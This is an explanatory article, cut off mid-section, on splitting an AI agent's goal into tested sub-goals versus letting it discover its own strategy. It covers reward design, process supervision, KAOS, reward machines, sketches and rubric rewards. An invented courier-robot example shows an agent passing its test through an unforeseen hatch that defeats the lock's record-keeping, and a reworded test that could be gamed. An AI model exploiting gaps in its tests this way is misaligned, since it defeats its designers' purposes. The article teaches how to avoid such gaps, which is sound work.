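# Splitting an agent's goal into tested sub-goals, or letting it find its own strategy

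## What are the two ways of getting an agent to a goal?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a language model that writes and runs code. Its designer has to decide how much of the agent's approach to fix in advance. One way is to split the goal into sub-goals (some writers call them sub-intentions), which are intermediate results meant to bring the agent closer to the main goal. The designer gives each sub-goal a success test, the criterion for judging whether the agent has met it, and usually also has a sketch of the solution, an outline fixed beforehand whose details the agent fills in. The other way is to write one success test for the end result and leave the rest to strategy discovery, the agent's own search for a way to the goal.

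Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, training in which an agent tries actions and those that earn more reward become more likely. Reward is a number that scores how well the agent did. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. The standard formal account comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, and it describes a loop. At each time step *t* the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. One step later the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns a reward and a new state. If the task ends at some last step *T*, the agent's aim is to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible on average:

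$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

The designer has to express everything they want through the agent's total reward. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that this is enough, because any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The hypothesis leaves open what the designer should reward. Sutton and Barto advise using reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded only for winning. If it were rewarded for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, it might find a way to capture pieces while losing the game.

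The same chapter describes a robot arm that earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, and loses a little at every step for jerky motion. Smoothness could be part of the goal or a hint about how to reach it. The rule against rewarding how an agent reaches its goal is therefore only as clear as the designer's idea of what the goal is.

### The courier robot

In an invented example, a courier robot has to bring a parcel from a locked store-room to a desk in the room next door. The key hangs on a hook down the corridor. At each move the robot can roll forward, turn left, turn right, close its gripper or open it, and the door opens when the robot rolls up to it holding the key. The designer has a route of thirty moves in mind: ten to get the key, ten to reach the door and open it, and ten to fetch the parcel and put it on the desk.

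The designer has overlooked a hatch in the wall between the store-room and the room with the desk. A robot that goes straight to the hatch can reach through, take the parcel and set it on the desk in eighteen moves, without needing the key.

Written as sub-goals, the task looks like this:

1. Get the key. Test: the gripper holds the key.
2. Open the store-room door. Test: the door sensor reads "open".
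3. Carry the parcel to the desk. Test: a scale in the desk registers the parcel.

Written as a single end test, it is one line: the scale in the desk registers the parcel.

Suppose the designer gives the robot one point the first time it passes each test, subtracts 0.01 per move to discourage delay, and ends the run when the parcel reaches the desk. The robot's total reward then differs between the two routes.

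| Route | Moves | Reward with three sub-goals | Reward with the end test only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 30 | 3 − 0.30 = 2.70 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Hatch | 18 | 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 | 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 |

With three sub-goals, training favours the long way round even if the robot stumbles on the hatch. Training with the end test favours the hatch once the robot finds it, but it may never do so, because until a parcel lands on the desk it gets no reward that distinguishes a promising start from a hopeless one. With the sub-goals, it gets a reward after ten good moves.

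The designer may or may not want the robot to use the hatch. If only the parcel matters, the hatch is a better solution, but a designer who didn't know about it will have set sub-goals that steer the robot away from it. But the door may be locked so that it can record who takes what. Using the hatch would then defeat the purpose of the lock, and the robot would still pass the end test, because a designer who didn't know about the hatch had no reason to make the test check the record.

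In Sutton and Barto's framework, the next state and reward may depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. If a test rewards the robot only once for picking up the key, the state must therefore record whether it has already done so. Sutton and Barto also treat the reward computation as outside the agent, even when the agent knows exactly how it works, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is a mathematical assumption, and a physical scale in a desk is beyond the robot's control only if someone builds it that way.

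### A plan step with its own test

Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960) were already describing behaviour in steps of this kind in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, which proposed a basic unit of behaviour called Test-Operate-Test-Exit. The usual example, described in the reference page *Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)*, is hammering a nail. A person tests whether the nail is flush, strikes it if it sticks up, tests again, and stops when it is flush. Units can nest, since striking the nail includes testing whether the hammer is up and raising it if it isn't. Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, trace the unit to cybernetics, the study of control by feedback, in which a system compares its present condition with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference. The 1960 book also contains an early version of the sketch. Its opening chapter, *Images and Plans*,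 describes everyday plans as "rough, sketchy, flexible anticipations". For example, a person decides while brushing their teeth to answer some letters after lunch, and works out the details letter by letter.

### From process to outcome

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought placed the two ways at opposite ends of a spectrum in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. In a process-based system, the task is split into parts that people can understand, and people supervise the reasoning steps directly. In an outcome-based system, training optimises the whole system end to end, and people supervise only the final result. The corresponding kinds of feedback are called process supervision and outcome supervision.

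People can trust an outcome-based system because it has scored well so far, and a process-based system because they understand what each part does and how the parts fit together. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier, near-identical telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because it consisted of well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan.

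A search engine can sit anywhere on the spectrum. At the outcome end, Ought's version represents every document and query as a list of numbers, which a neural network uses to fetch documents. Training adjusts the network and the numbers until users rate the results highly, without anyone stating what makes a result good. At the process end, the designers first write down an ideal procedure for judging a result. They split the question "Is this result trustworthy?" into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and include considerations similar to PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages by the links that point to them. They then train a separate network to answer each small question. The version in between keeps these questions and uses users' ratings only for a few choices, such as how much weight each answer gets. The ratings can therefore change how much expertise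 counts, but not what the expertise network measures.

The courier robot with its three sub-goals falls somewhere between process supervision and outcome-based training. The test for the key checks only the result of ten moves, so the robot still finds its own strategy within each leg. Ought puts Eric Drexler's "CAIS", a picture of AI as a collection of separate services, in the same region, because each service has a clear role but is individually outcome-based. Full process supervision of the courier would mean judging single moves, such as whether a left turn at this corner is sensible. Even then, some outcome-based optimisation would remain. Ought concedes that this is true of all neural networks, since training sets the numbers inside them to whatever makes the network as a whole work.

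Ought prefers the process end, partly for safety and partly because the outcomes of some tasks arrive too late to train on. For example, a thirty-year forecast can't be scored until the thirty years are over.

The most important claim in Ought's post is about systems in the middle. When all the meaningful parts of such a system are trained on one overall measure, the training "messes with the meaning of the components" until nobody can interpret them in isolation. The training uses backpropagation, which traces an error in the final result back through a network and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it. This improves the measure, but nothing in the measure holds the parts to their original jobs. In the search engine, a network that began by estimating the author's expertise would still be labelled "expertise", but it would drift towards whatever output raises the users' ratings once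 the rest of the system has processed it.

Ought's example is MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. It has three networks. The first turns observations into an internal state, the second takes a state and an action and produces the next state, and the third estimates from a state how good the position is and which moves are likely. Training adjusts all three jointly, for reward and for consistency with one another, so the second network need not contain anything a person would recognise as the rules of chess, even though it looks like a model of the game.

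"Need not" is weaker than "does not", and the post argues its case without reporting an experiment, so how far the parts drift in a given system would have to be measured. The claim that designers will give in to the temptation has better support because, as Ought acknowledges, end-to-end systems had already displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing by 2022. A commenter on Ought's post argued that reuse pushes designers the other way. A maker of robot arms could train one network to go straight from camera images to motor commands, or it could join a general vision network to a general action network, with a shared description of objects in between, and spread the cost of training both over many products. This seems right for parts that many products share, which have to keep their meaning because each product relies on it, but a part used in only one product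 has no such protection.

### What "using sub-goals" can mean

Agents that use sub-goals can be very different, depending on who writes the sub-goals, whether the sub-goals shape training or only steer the finished agent, and whether the end result also earns a score. One of these choices does not determine the others.

Either the designer or the system itself can set the sub-goals. The system may divide up the task as it works, and Ought remarks that dividing a task is just another sub-task. For example, a courier robot rewarded only when the parcel arrives might work out unaided that it needs the key before it can open the door. That robot has sub-goals, but it is still discovering its own strategy. So finding sub-goals in an agent's plan isn't evidence that a designer chose the route.

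In training, the agent gets reward for passing a test, and the reward changes its policy. A courier trained on the three tests still favours the key and the door after the designer removes the tests. Sub-goals can also be used only at run time, with no learning involved. A supervising program sends the robot for the key, checks the gripper, and only then sends it to the door. The loop for hammering a nail works like this, and so does Ought's procedure for finding out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A person, or a language model that wasn't trained for the procedure, can clarify the question, search for studies, and check whether each one addresses the question in a similar population, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They then discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. If no studies are left, they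 relax the question and search again.

Training a robot on the three tests gives it a policy that favours the door. If the robot is instead trained on the end test and then run under a checklist, its policy may favour the hatch, with only the checklist to prevent it from going that way.

Scores for sub-goals can replace a score for the end result or be used alongside it. Ought describes a question-answering system that writes a web search, picks out extracts and composes an answer. The pure process version trains each of these steps separately on human demonstrations or feedback. Ought places WebGPT, which OpenAI built in 2021, between process-based and outcome-based systems because it keeps the steps but learns its search strategy from ratings of the final answers. It can therefore learn to use a query that no person would have typed if that query leads to good answers. Ought also imagines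 a business adviser that relies less on outcomes. It imitates decisions that looked good to people beforehand, and uses predicted long-term results only to choose between options that look about equally good.

A designer can make this choice without noticing. The courier's third sub-goal happens to have the same test as the whole task, so rewarding all three sub-goals also rewards the delivery. If the designer changed that third test to "the gripper holds the parcel", which sounds like a harmless rewording, a robot could earn all three points by picking up the parcel and parking in the store-room with it.

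## How does a designer write down sub-goals, tests and a sketch?

Splitting a goal into sub-goals only helps if achieving all the sub-goals achieves the goal. A method called KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") sets an exact standard for this. It comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out, before a system is built, what it must achieve. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde traces the method to more than fifteen years of research and industrial projects.

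### When sub-goals add up to the goal

KAOS separates goals from domain properties. A goal prescribes something, for example that a train's doors stay closed while it moves. A domain property describes the world and holds whatever the system does, for example that a train is moving exactly when its speed isn't zero. A set of sub-goals *SG*₁ to *SG*ₙ correctly refines a goal *G*, given the known domain properties *Dom*, if it meets three conditions:

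$$\{SG_1, \dots, SG_n, Dom\} \models G \qquad \text{(completeness)}$$

$$\{SG_1, \dots, SG_n, Dom\} \not\models \text{false} \qquad \text{(consistency)}$$

$$\{\textstyle\bigwedge_{j \neq i} SG_j, Dom\} \not\models G \ \text{ for each } i \qquad \text{(minimality)}$$

The symbol ⊨ means "guarantees", so the statement on its right holds in every course of events where the statements on its left all hold. Completeness means that meeting all the sub-goals guarantees the goal. Consistency means that some course of events can satisfy all the sub-goals. It needs its own condition because contradictory statements guarantee anything, so contradictory sub-goals would pass the completeness test. Minimality means that the guarantee fails if the designer drops any one sub-goal. Van Lamsweerde points out in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* that, in practice, incomplete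 refinements leave requirements out and non-minimal ones add requirements that nobody needs.

The courier robot's sub-goals were to get the key, open the store-room door and carry the parcel to the desk. They are complete, but only because the last one restates the goal. Even that one relies on the domain property that the scale in the desk registers the parcel only when the parcel is there. KAOS has a standard way to make such assumptions explicit. If an agent can't observe a quantity directly, the designer writes the sub-goal in terms of something the agent can observe and adds a second sub-goal requiring the two to match. For example, a train controller's requirement refers to measured speed, and a second sub-goal requires the measurement to be accurate.

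The courier's sub-goals are also consistent, since the robot can hold the key at one moment and the parcel at another. But if the designer worried about lost keys and added "keep hold of the key until the parcel is delivered", a robot whose gripper can hold only one thing could not satisfy the whole list by carrying the parcel.

The list fails because it is not minimal. Delivering the parcel guarantees the goal by itself, so the key and door sub-goals are redundant. They would be redundant even if there were no hatch, because a robot that could only use the door would have to fetch the key whether or not anyone had listed it.

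The designer can repair the list with what KAOS calls the milestone pattern. A goal of the form "whenever *C* holds, *T* eventually holds" follows from two sub-goals with a milestone *M* between them:

$$C \Rightarrow \Diamond M, \quad M \Rightarrow \Diamond T \quad \text{together guarantee} \quad C \Rightarrow \Diamond T$$

The symbol ◇ means "at some point in the future". In van Lamsweerde's example, an ambulance must reach the scene within 14 minutes of a report, and the two milestones are that someone allocates an ambulance and that its crew sets off. For the courier, the chain would be that once someone orders a delivery, the robot eventually holds the key; once it holds the key, the door eventually opens; and once the door has opened, the parcel eventually reaches the desk. This chain is complete, and it is also minimal because removing any link breaks the guarantee.

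Even a minimal chain may not be the only way to reach the goal. KAOS lets a designer list alternative sets of sub-goals under one parent, any of which is enough, and the hatch would belong in one of these sets. But the designer wouldn't discover a missing alternative by checking the three conditions. It is more useful to ask the two questions that KAOS analysts ask as they build a model, "how?" to find the sub-goals below a goal and "why?" to find the goal above it. Asking why the robot has to open the door might reveal that the lock exists to record who takes what. The record then becomes part of the goal, and opening the door is no longer superfluous, because a delivery alone doesn't guarantee a record.

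Missing sub-goals can be harder to spot than superfluous ones. Van Lamsweerde describes a train that must move from its current block of track to the next. A designer might write only two sub-goals: the signal eventually turns to "go", and a train on its block with the signal at "go" eventually moves on. The missing sub-goal is that the train waits on its block until it moves to the next one. Without it, the train might roll back to the previous block before the signal changes, and the second sub-goal would no longer apply. The courier's designer could make the same mistake by telling the robot to take the key to the door and to open the door if it is there with the key, but forgetting to tell it to keep hold of the key until the door is open.

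A solver found the train's backward move by searching for a sequence of events in which every sub-goal and domain property held but the goal still failed. The user has to cap the length of the sequences, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the refinement is complete. A designer can prove completeness with a theorem prover, which needs an expert, or by reusing a pattern that someone has already proved. All of these methods depend on *Dom*, so a designer who lists "the door is the only way out of the store-room" as a domain property can prove things that are false in the actual building.

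In KAOS, designers therefore also look for obstacles, which are conditions that could occur and would guarantee that a goal fails. For example, an ambulance crew gets lost if it is in an unfamiliar area and its GPS isn't working. A missing key is an obstacle to the courier's first sub-goal. Hanging the key back on its hook is somebody else's job. Van Lamsweerde calls this kind of sub-goal an expectation because the software can't enforce it. The designer could add a sub-goal, such as checking the hook and calling for help if it is empty.

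### Options and reward machines

KAOS specifies what sub-goals must achieve, but a learning agent needs them in a form it can run. Notations for this differ in how much of the route to a sub-goal they fix, and options can fix the most. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a course of action with three parts: a start set *I*, the states in which the agent may begin the option; a policy *π*, which gives the probability of each action in each state; and a stopping condition *β*, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state. The agent picks an option available in its current state and follows that option's policy. After each action, the option ends with the probability that *β* gives for the new state. When it ends, the agent picks another.

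Their example is an option for opening a door. The agent can start it wherever there is a door. The policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and the option ends when the agent recognises that the door is open. The courier's first sub-goal would become an option that starts when the gripper is empty, follows a policy for reaching the hook, and stops when the gripper holds the key.

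A stopping condition can cover failure as well as success. Sutton and colleagues describe an option for docking a mobile robot with its charger that ends when the robot has docked or loses sight of the charger. A designer may also want an option to give up after, say, twenty moves. The simplest kind of option can't do this, because its decision to stop can depend only on the current state, which contains no move count. Sutton and colleagues therefore allow a broader kind, whose decisions can depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

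They also specify that when options run in sequence, the agent skips the second option if the first ends in a state outside the second's start set. A courier that gave up looking for the key would therefore skip "open the door" and go on to "fetch the parcel", unless the start set for "fetch the parcel" required an open door. The start sets must therefore make each step depend on the one before it, as the links do in the KAOS chain.

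An agent with long options can still leave the designer's route if it can also choose single actions, which count as options that last one step. A courier with both could still find the hatch, whereas one with only the three long options would need learning to change the policies inside them.

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced a notation that fixes the tests and leaves the moves open, in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A reward machine is a small diagram of states and transitions that keeps track of how far the task has got. A labelling function turns what happens in the environment into events, such as "the gripper holds the key". Each event can move the machine to a new state and pay a reward. This is the courier's machine:

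| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Gripper holds the key | Key collected | 1 |
| Key collected | Door sensor reads "open" | Door opened | 1 |
| Door opened | Scale registers the parcel | Finished | 1 |
| Start, or key collected | Scale registers the parcel | Finished | 1 |
| Any unfinished state | Anything else | No change | 0 |

Every move also costs 0.01, as before. The machine's state supplies the memory that a once-only reward needs.

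The fourth row covers the hatch. Without that row, a parcel that arrived before the door had opened would earn nothing and wouldn't end the run. Writing out the table makes the designer decide what should happen when events come in an unexpected order, which a plain list of sub-goals leaves open. A designer who approves of the hatch can split the row in two, giving 3 points for a delivery from the start state and 2 for a delivery after the robot has collected the key. Every delivery then earns a total of 3 points before the deduction for moves, so the route with the fewest moves scores highest. Going straight to the hatch earns 3 − 0.18 = 2.82, against 2.70 for the door, and fetching the key first only adds moves. If both rows gave 3 points, the robot would do best to collect the key for an extra point and then use the hatch. To forbid the hatch, the designer can keep the single row and set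 its reward to 0.

The learning algorithm can use the table as well as the rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method learns a separate policy for each machine state. After each move the robot makes, the method works out what that move would have earned in every machine state and updates all the policies. They proved that the method converges on a policy that earns the most reward possible when the environment is small enough for the agent to store a value for every combination of state and action. Methods that learn each sub-task in isolation lack this guarantee, because the best way to finish one sub-task may leave the agent badly placed for the next. The guarantee applies only to the rewards in the table, so with a 1 in the fourth row, the best policy still goes through the door.

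### Policy sketches

A designer can also list the sub-tasks in order without writing tests for them. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) gave a learning agent several tasks, each with a short list of sub-task names. In a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, the lists for making planks and making sticks both began with "get wood". The agent received no definition of "get wood" and earned reward only when it finished a task.

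Each label has its own sub-policy, a small neural network that either chooses an action or stops. When it stops, the next sub-policy on the list takes over. Every task whose list includes "get wood" uses the same network for it. After each batch of attempts, training makes an action more likely if the reward that followed it was higher than the estimated reward from that state in that task. Each task needs its own estimates because tasks with different rewards can share a sub-policy.

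The labels get their meaning from being shared across tasks. If the agent had only one task, its first sub-policy could do the whole task while the others stopped immediately. A sub-policy listed for both planks and sticks has to do something useful for both, and getting wood is the obvious candidate.

The agent also needs its tasks in a sensible order. An agent acting at random almost never completes a task with four or five sub-tasks, so it has no reward to learn from. Andreas and colleagues started with the tasks that had the fewest sub-tasks, and allowed longer ones once the average reward on every current task had passed 0.8 out of 1. Within the current set, they more often chose tasks the agent was doing badly at.

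In the crafting game, the agent with shared sub-policies completed 89% of its tasks. A learner with a separate policy for each task completed 44%, and one that tried to discover its own options completed 47%. A single network that received the whole sketch as an extra input completed only 49%. So the information in the sketch wasn't enough, and most of the gain came from building the agent out of parts that match the labels.

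Andreas and colleagues then tried two tasks held back from training. Given the new sketches and no further practice, the agent with shared sub-policies completed them 77% of the time, against 1% for the single network. When the agent had to work out a suitable list of labels itself, it completed them 76% of the time. The paper describes the other learners' rewards on these tasks as negligible, which understates the 42% reached by the learner that discovered its own options. These were small networks in simple worlds, and the figures are now useful mainly for comparing ways of using a sketch.

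The 77% is also relevant to Ought's worry that parts lose their meaning when training optimises them all for one final result. The sub-policies were trained this way and still worked in combinations that training had never included. This fits the objection that reuse protects meaning, because the sub-policies had to work in many tasks.

A sketch can still commit the agent to a poor route. In another experiment the agent had to cross a maze with keys and locked doors, and its sketch listed the direction to take from each room to the next. Andreas and colleagues note that the listed route always worked but shorter ones might exist.

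### Planning sketches

Planners search through possible sequences of actions for one that reaches the goal, rather than learning by trial and error. Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner devised a kind of sketch for planners that defines the sub-goals but leaves how to reach them entirely to the search. The sketch is a set of rules about features, which are facts or counts that the planner can read off any state. A rule of the form *C* ↦ *E* means that when condition *C* holds, the planner should reach a state in which the features have changed as *E* describes. Features that the rule doesn't mention must end up unchanged.

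Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Language-Based Causal Representation Learning*, use an agent that is close to the courier robot. It moves around a grid and has to take packages, one at a time, to a target cell. Let *n* be the number of packages it has yet to deliver, and let *H* mean that it is holding one. One possible sketch has a single rule:

$$\{n > 0\} \mapsto \{n{\downarrow}\}$$

While any packages remain, the agent must reach a state in which fewer remain. Another sketch splits each delivery in two:

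$$\{\neg H\} \mapsto \{H\}, \qquad \{n > 0, H\} \mapsto \{n{\downarrow}, \neg H\}$$

An agent with empty hands must pick up a package, and an agent holding one must deliver it. The first rule doesn't mention *n*, so *n* must stay the same. Picking up a package that the agent has already delivered therefore doesn't count, because it would raise *n*. Neither sketch specifies a path. A full policy in the same notation needs four rules and two more features, the distances to the nearest package and to the target. Every move must satisfy one of the policy's rules, whereas a sketch rule can take any number of moves to satisfy.

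Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2021) describe the planner that uses these sketches in *Expressing and Exploiting the Common Subgoal Structure of Classical Planning Domains*. The planner searches from its current state for the nearest state that satisfies either a rule or the overall goal, moves there, and repeats until it reaches the overall goal.

How hard each search is depends on its width. The planner describes a state by atoms, elementary facts such as "the agent is in cell 4" or "the agent holds package 2". A search called IW(1) works outwards from the starting state and discards each new state unless it makes some atom true for the first time. IW(2) also keeps states that make a new pair of atoms true together, and IW(*k*) does the same for groups of up to *k*. The width of a problem is the smallest *k* for which there is a chain of stepping stones, each a group of at most *k* atoms,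 with these properties:

- The first stepping stone is true at the start.
- Any shortest plan for one stepping stone becomes a shortest plan for the next by adding a single action.
- Any shortest plan for the last stepping stone is a shortest plan for the whole problem.

If the width is at most *k*, IW(*k*) is certain to find a shortest solution.

The one-rule sketch produces problems of width 2 because an agent that has picked up a package has to carry it across cells the search has already visited. IW(1) discards those states because neither being in the cell nor holding the package is new, while IW(2) keeps them because the combination is new. Under the two-rule sketch, each search covers only the walk to a package or only the walk to the target. The intermediate steps are then single cells, so the width is 1.

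Bounded width comes with a guarantee on the planner's running time. With *N* atoms, at most *b* actions available in any state, |Φ| features, and a sketch of width *k*, Drexler and colleagues put the time at

$$O\left(b\,N^{|\Phi| + 2k - 1}\right)$$

One search takes at most about *bN*²ᵏ⁻¹ steps, and the planner needs at most about *N* to the power |Φ| searches, because there can be only about that many combinations of feature values. The exponent in the total depends only on the sketch, so the bound is *bN*⁴ for the one-rule sketch and *bN*³ for the two-rule sketch, however many packages there are.

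One condition of the guarantee is that the planner never goes round in circles, which the designer can often check by crossing out rules. A rule can be crossed out if it lowers a count that no remaining rule can raise, or changes a yes-or-no feature that no remaining rule changes back. In the two-rule sketch, the designer can cross out the delivery rule because it lowers *n* and nothing raises it. No remaining rule then reverses picking up a package, so the pickup rule can be crossed out too. With every rule crossed out, the sketch is certain to finish. If the rules were just "pick up a package" and "put it down", neither could be crossed out, and the agent might repeat them forever.

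The features must also be quick to compute. Drexler and colleagues point out that a designer could otherwise use the exact distance to the goal as a feature and write one rule, "reduce it". Every problem would then look trivial, because all the difficulty would be in calculating the distance. Their hand-written sketches cover benchmark problems that a similar planner without sketches fails to solve. But all of these problems can be solved reasonably fast if the plan needn't be the shortest, and no sketch of bounded width exists for intractable problems.

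In a planning version of the courier, the robot's route depends on the rules. With the single rule "get the parcel delivered", a wide enough search would find the hatch, because the shortest plan, at 18 moves, uses it. If the designer adds a rule for getting the key, the search stops at the hook after ten moves, and the robot sets off on the long route.

### Criteria in ordinary language

Sensors and counts can't determine whether an answer to a medical question is good or an essay is clear. In KAOS, these are soft goals, which a system can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree but never in a clear-cut way. From 2025, developers increasingly handled soft goals in training with rubrics, lists of criteria in ordinary language that another language model uses to score each answer. HealthBench, a medical test set that OpenAI published in May 2025, uses this format, and physicians wrote its criteria.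 Each criterion carries positive or negative points, a language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the total for those criteria divided by the positive points available.

An invented rubric for the question "I've been tired for a month. Should I start taking iron tablets?" might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Advises a blood test before taking iron | +5 |
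| Names another common cause of tiredness | +3 |
| Lists a symptom that needs prompt medical attention | +2 |
| Recommends a dose without a test result | −4 |

An answer that advises a blood test and mentions poor sleep scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8. One that meets all three positive criteria but also recommends a dose scores 0.6. An answer that only advises the blood test scores 0.5, although it may be safer than the one that recommends a dose. The weights in a rubric determine which failures an answer can make up for by meeting other criteria. A KAOS refinement doesn't allow this, because the goal follows only when every sub-goal holds.

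Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a language model on such scores in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They compared two ways of using a rubric. The judge either marks each criterion separately, and a formula adds up the weighted results, or sees the whole list, weighs the criteria itself and gives one overall score. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, their best version scored up to 28% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall rating without a rubric. However, HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so it favours a model that has learned to satisfy criteria of this kind.

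A checklist can also come from the user's request. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues turned each instruction into a list of yes-or-no requirements. A language model judged the answers, and small programs checked the items that code can verify, such as a word limit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, this way and tested it on five benchmarks. Of the methods they compared, only theirs improved the model on all five. The model gained 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which both test how well a model follows instructions, and 3 on Arena-Hard, which compares general answers. The gain on Arena-Hard may be smaller because some of what makes an answer good never appears as a requirement in the instruction.

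## How much work does splitting a goal save?

The simplest argument for sub-goals is a calculation about search, which Richard Korf analysed in *Planning as Search* (1987). Suppose an agent has *b* choices at every step and needs *d* steps to reach the goal. If it tries sequences of choices blindly, it may have to examine about *b* to the power *d* of them. Now suppose the designer supplies *k* sub-goals, evenly spaced along the way, with the goal itself as the last. The agent runs *k* short searches, one after another, and each covers only *d*/*k* steps:

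$$b^d \quad \text{against} \quad k \, b^{d/k}$$

With three choices at each of 12 steps, a search for the whole route examines up to 3¹² = 531,441 sequences. If four sub-goals divide the route into three-step stages, the search examines up to 4 × 3³ = 108. Once the agent has found a three-step way to the first sub-goal, it can ignore the other 26 three-step sequences and all the longer routes that begin with them.

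If the sub-goals stay three steps apart as tasks get longer, the amount of search grows in proportion to the length of the task. A 24-step task with eight sub-goals requires searching 216 action sequences, against about 282 billion without them. Craig Knoblock formalized this result in *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning*, proving that planning first in outline and then in detail can reduce an exponential search to a linear one. He added that the proof's assumptions would be hard to guarantee in general.

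The calculation assumes that the sub-goals are evenly spaced. If the four legs take one, one, one and nine steps, the total rises to 19,692, nearly all of it from the last leg. It also assumes that the agent never has to go back. A courier robot that reached the key with a flat battery would have met its first sub-goal but be unable to continue. And the calculation leaves out the work of choosing the sub-goals, although whoever wrote them had to know a good deal about the solution.

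However, sub-goals can save work even if they don't lie on the shortest route. The courier has five possible actions at each move, so a blind search for the 18-move route through the hatch could examine 5¹⁸ sequences, or about 3.8 trillion. The designer's route is 12 moves longer, but with a sub-goal every ten moves, the search could examine only 3 × 5¹⁰ sequences, or about 29 million, which is roughly 130,000 times fewer.

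These figures count every sequence of moves separately, even when two sequences leave the robot in the same situation. If the floor has 200 squares, the robot can face four ways, and there are ten possible combinations of key, door and parcel, there are only 8,000 situations. A search that skips situations it has already examined will examine at most 8,000, however long the route is, and sub-goals can save only part of that work. Exponential savings are more plausible in tasks like writing a proof or a program, where the number of possible situations is enormous.

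### When one sub-goal undoes another

Korf's calculation also assumes that a sub-goal stays reached while the agent works on the next. The standard counterexample is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman studied in the early 1970s while building a program that planned how to stack blocks. Block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

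The obvious sub-goals are "A is on B" and "B is on C". If the agent starts with the first, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then can't move B onto C without taking A off again. If it starts with "B is on C", it achieves that in one move, but then has to dismantle the pile to reach A at the bottom. The best plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The first move prepares for "A is on B", the second achieves "B is on C", and the third achieves "A is on B".

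These sub-goals meet all three KAOS conditions for a correct refinement. Together they guarantee the tower, they can both be true at once, and neither is redundant. But meeting these conditions doesn't ensure that an agent can reach the sub-goals one at a time. The designer can fix the list by putting "C is on the table" first, followed by "B is on C" and "A is on B", so that each sub-goal stays true until the end. However, a designer who knows to add the first sub-goal has already solved most of the puzzle.

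For some puzzles, there is no known list of sub-goals that can be reached in order without undoing earlier ones. Korf (1985) observed this problem in every known method for the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube. His solution was to search for macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that may disturb the finished pieces along the way but restore them by the end. The agent can then reach its sub-goals in order, provided they are tested only at the end of each sequence.

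### Keeping finished work

Sub-goals can also limit how much work an agent loses when something goes wrong. Herbert Simon illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go. If he has to put it down to answer the telephone, it falls apart and he starts again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

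Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 each time either man adds a part. Tempus then finishes a watch in only about four of every 100,000 attempts. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, but he finishes a unit at the first attempt 90% of the time. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. If we count every part added, including the wasted ones, the ratio is closer to 2,000, because Tempus needs about 2.3 million parts per watch and Hora about 1,170.

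Hora's method depends on units that hold together when he puts them down and that also belong in the finished watch. In the Sussman anomaly, A on B is a stable unit, but it is on the table when it needs to be on C.

Testing each step can make an agent much more reliable while adding few extra steps. If a task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly only 67% of the time. Suppose a perfect test follows every step and the agent may retry a failed step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.04% of the time, so the whole task succeeds about 99% of the time. Including retries, the agent takes an average of 20.4 steps.

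The position of the test matters. With a single perfect test at the end and one chance to repeat the whole task, the agent succeeds only 89% of the time and takes 26.6 steps on average. Both calculations assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is reasonable for random slips, but an agent that has misunderstood a step will probably get it wrong again. The test must also catch every error, because the agent won't retry a bad step that passes.

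### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, uses a language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier in 2025, other researchers had found that single language models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

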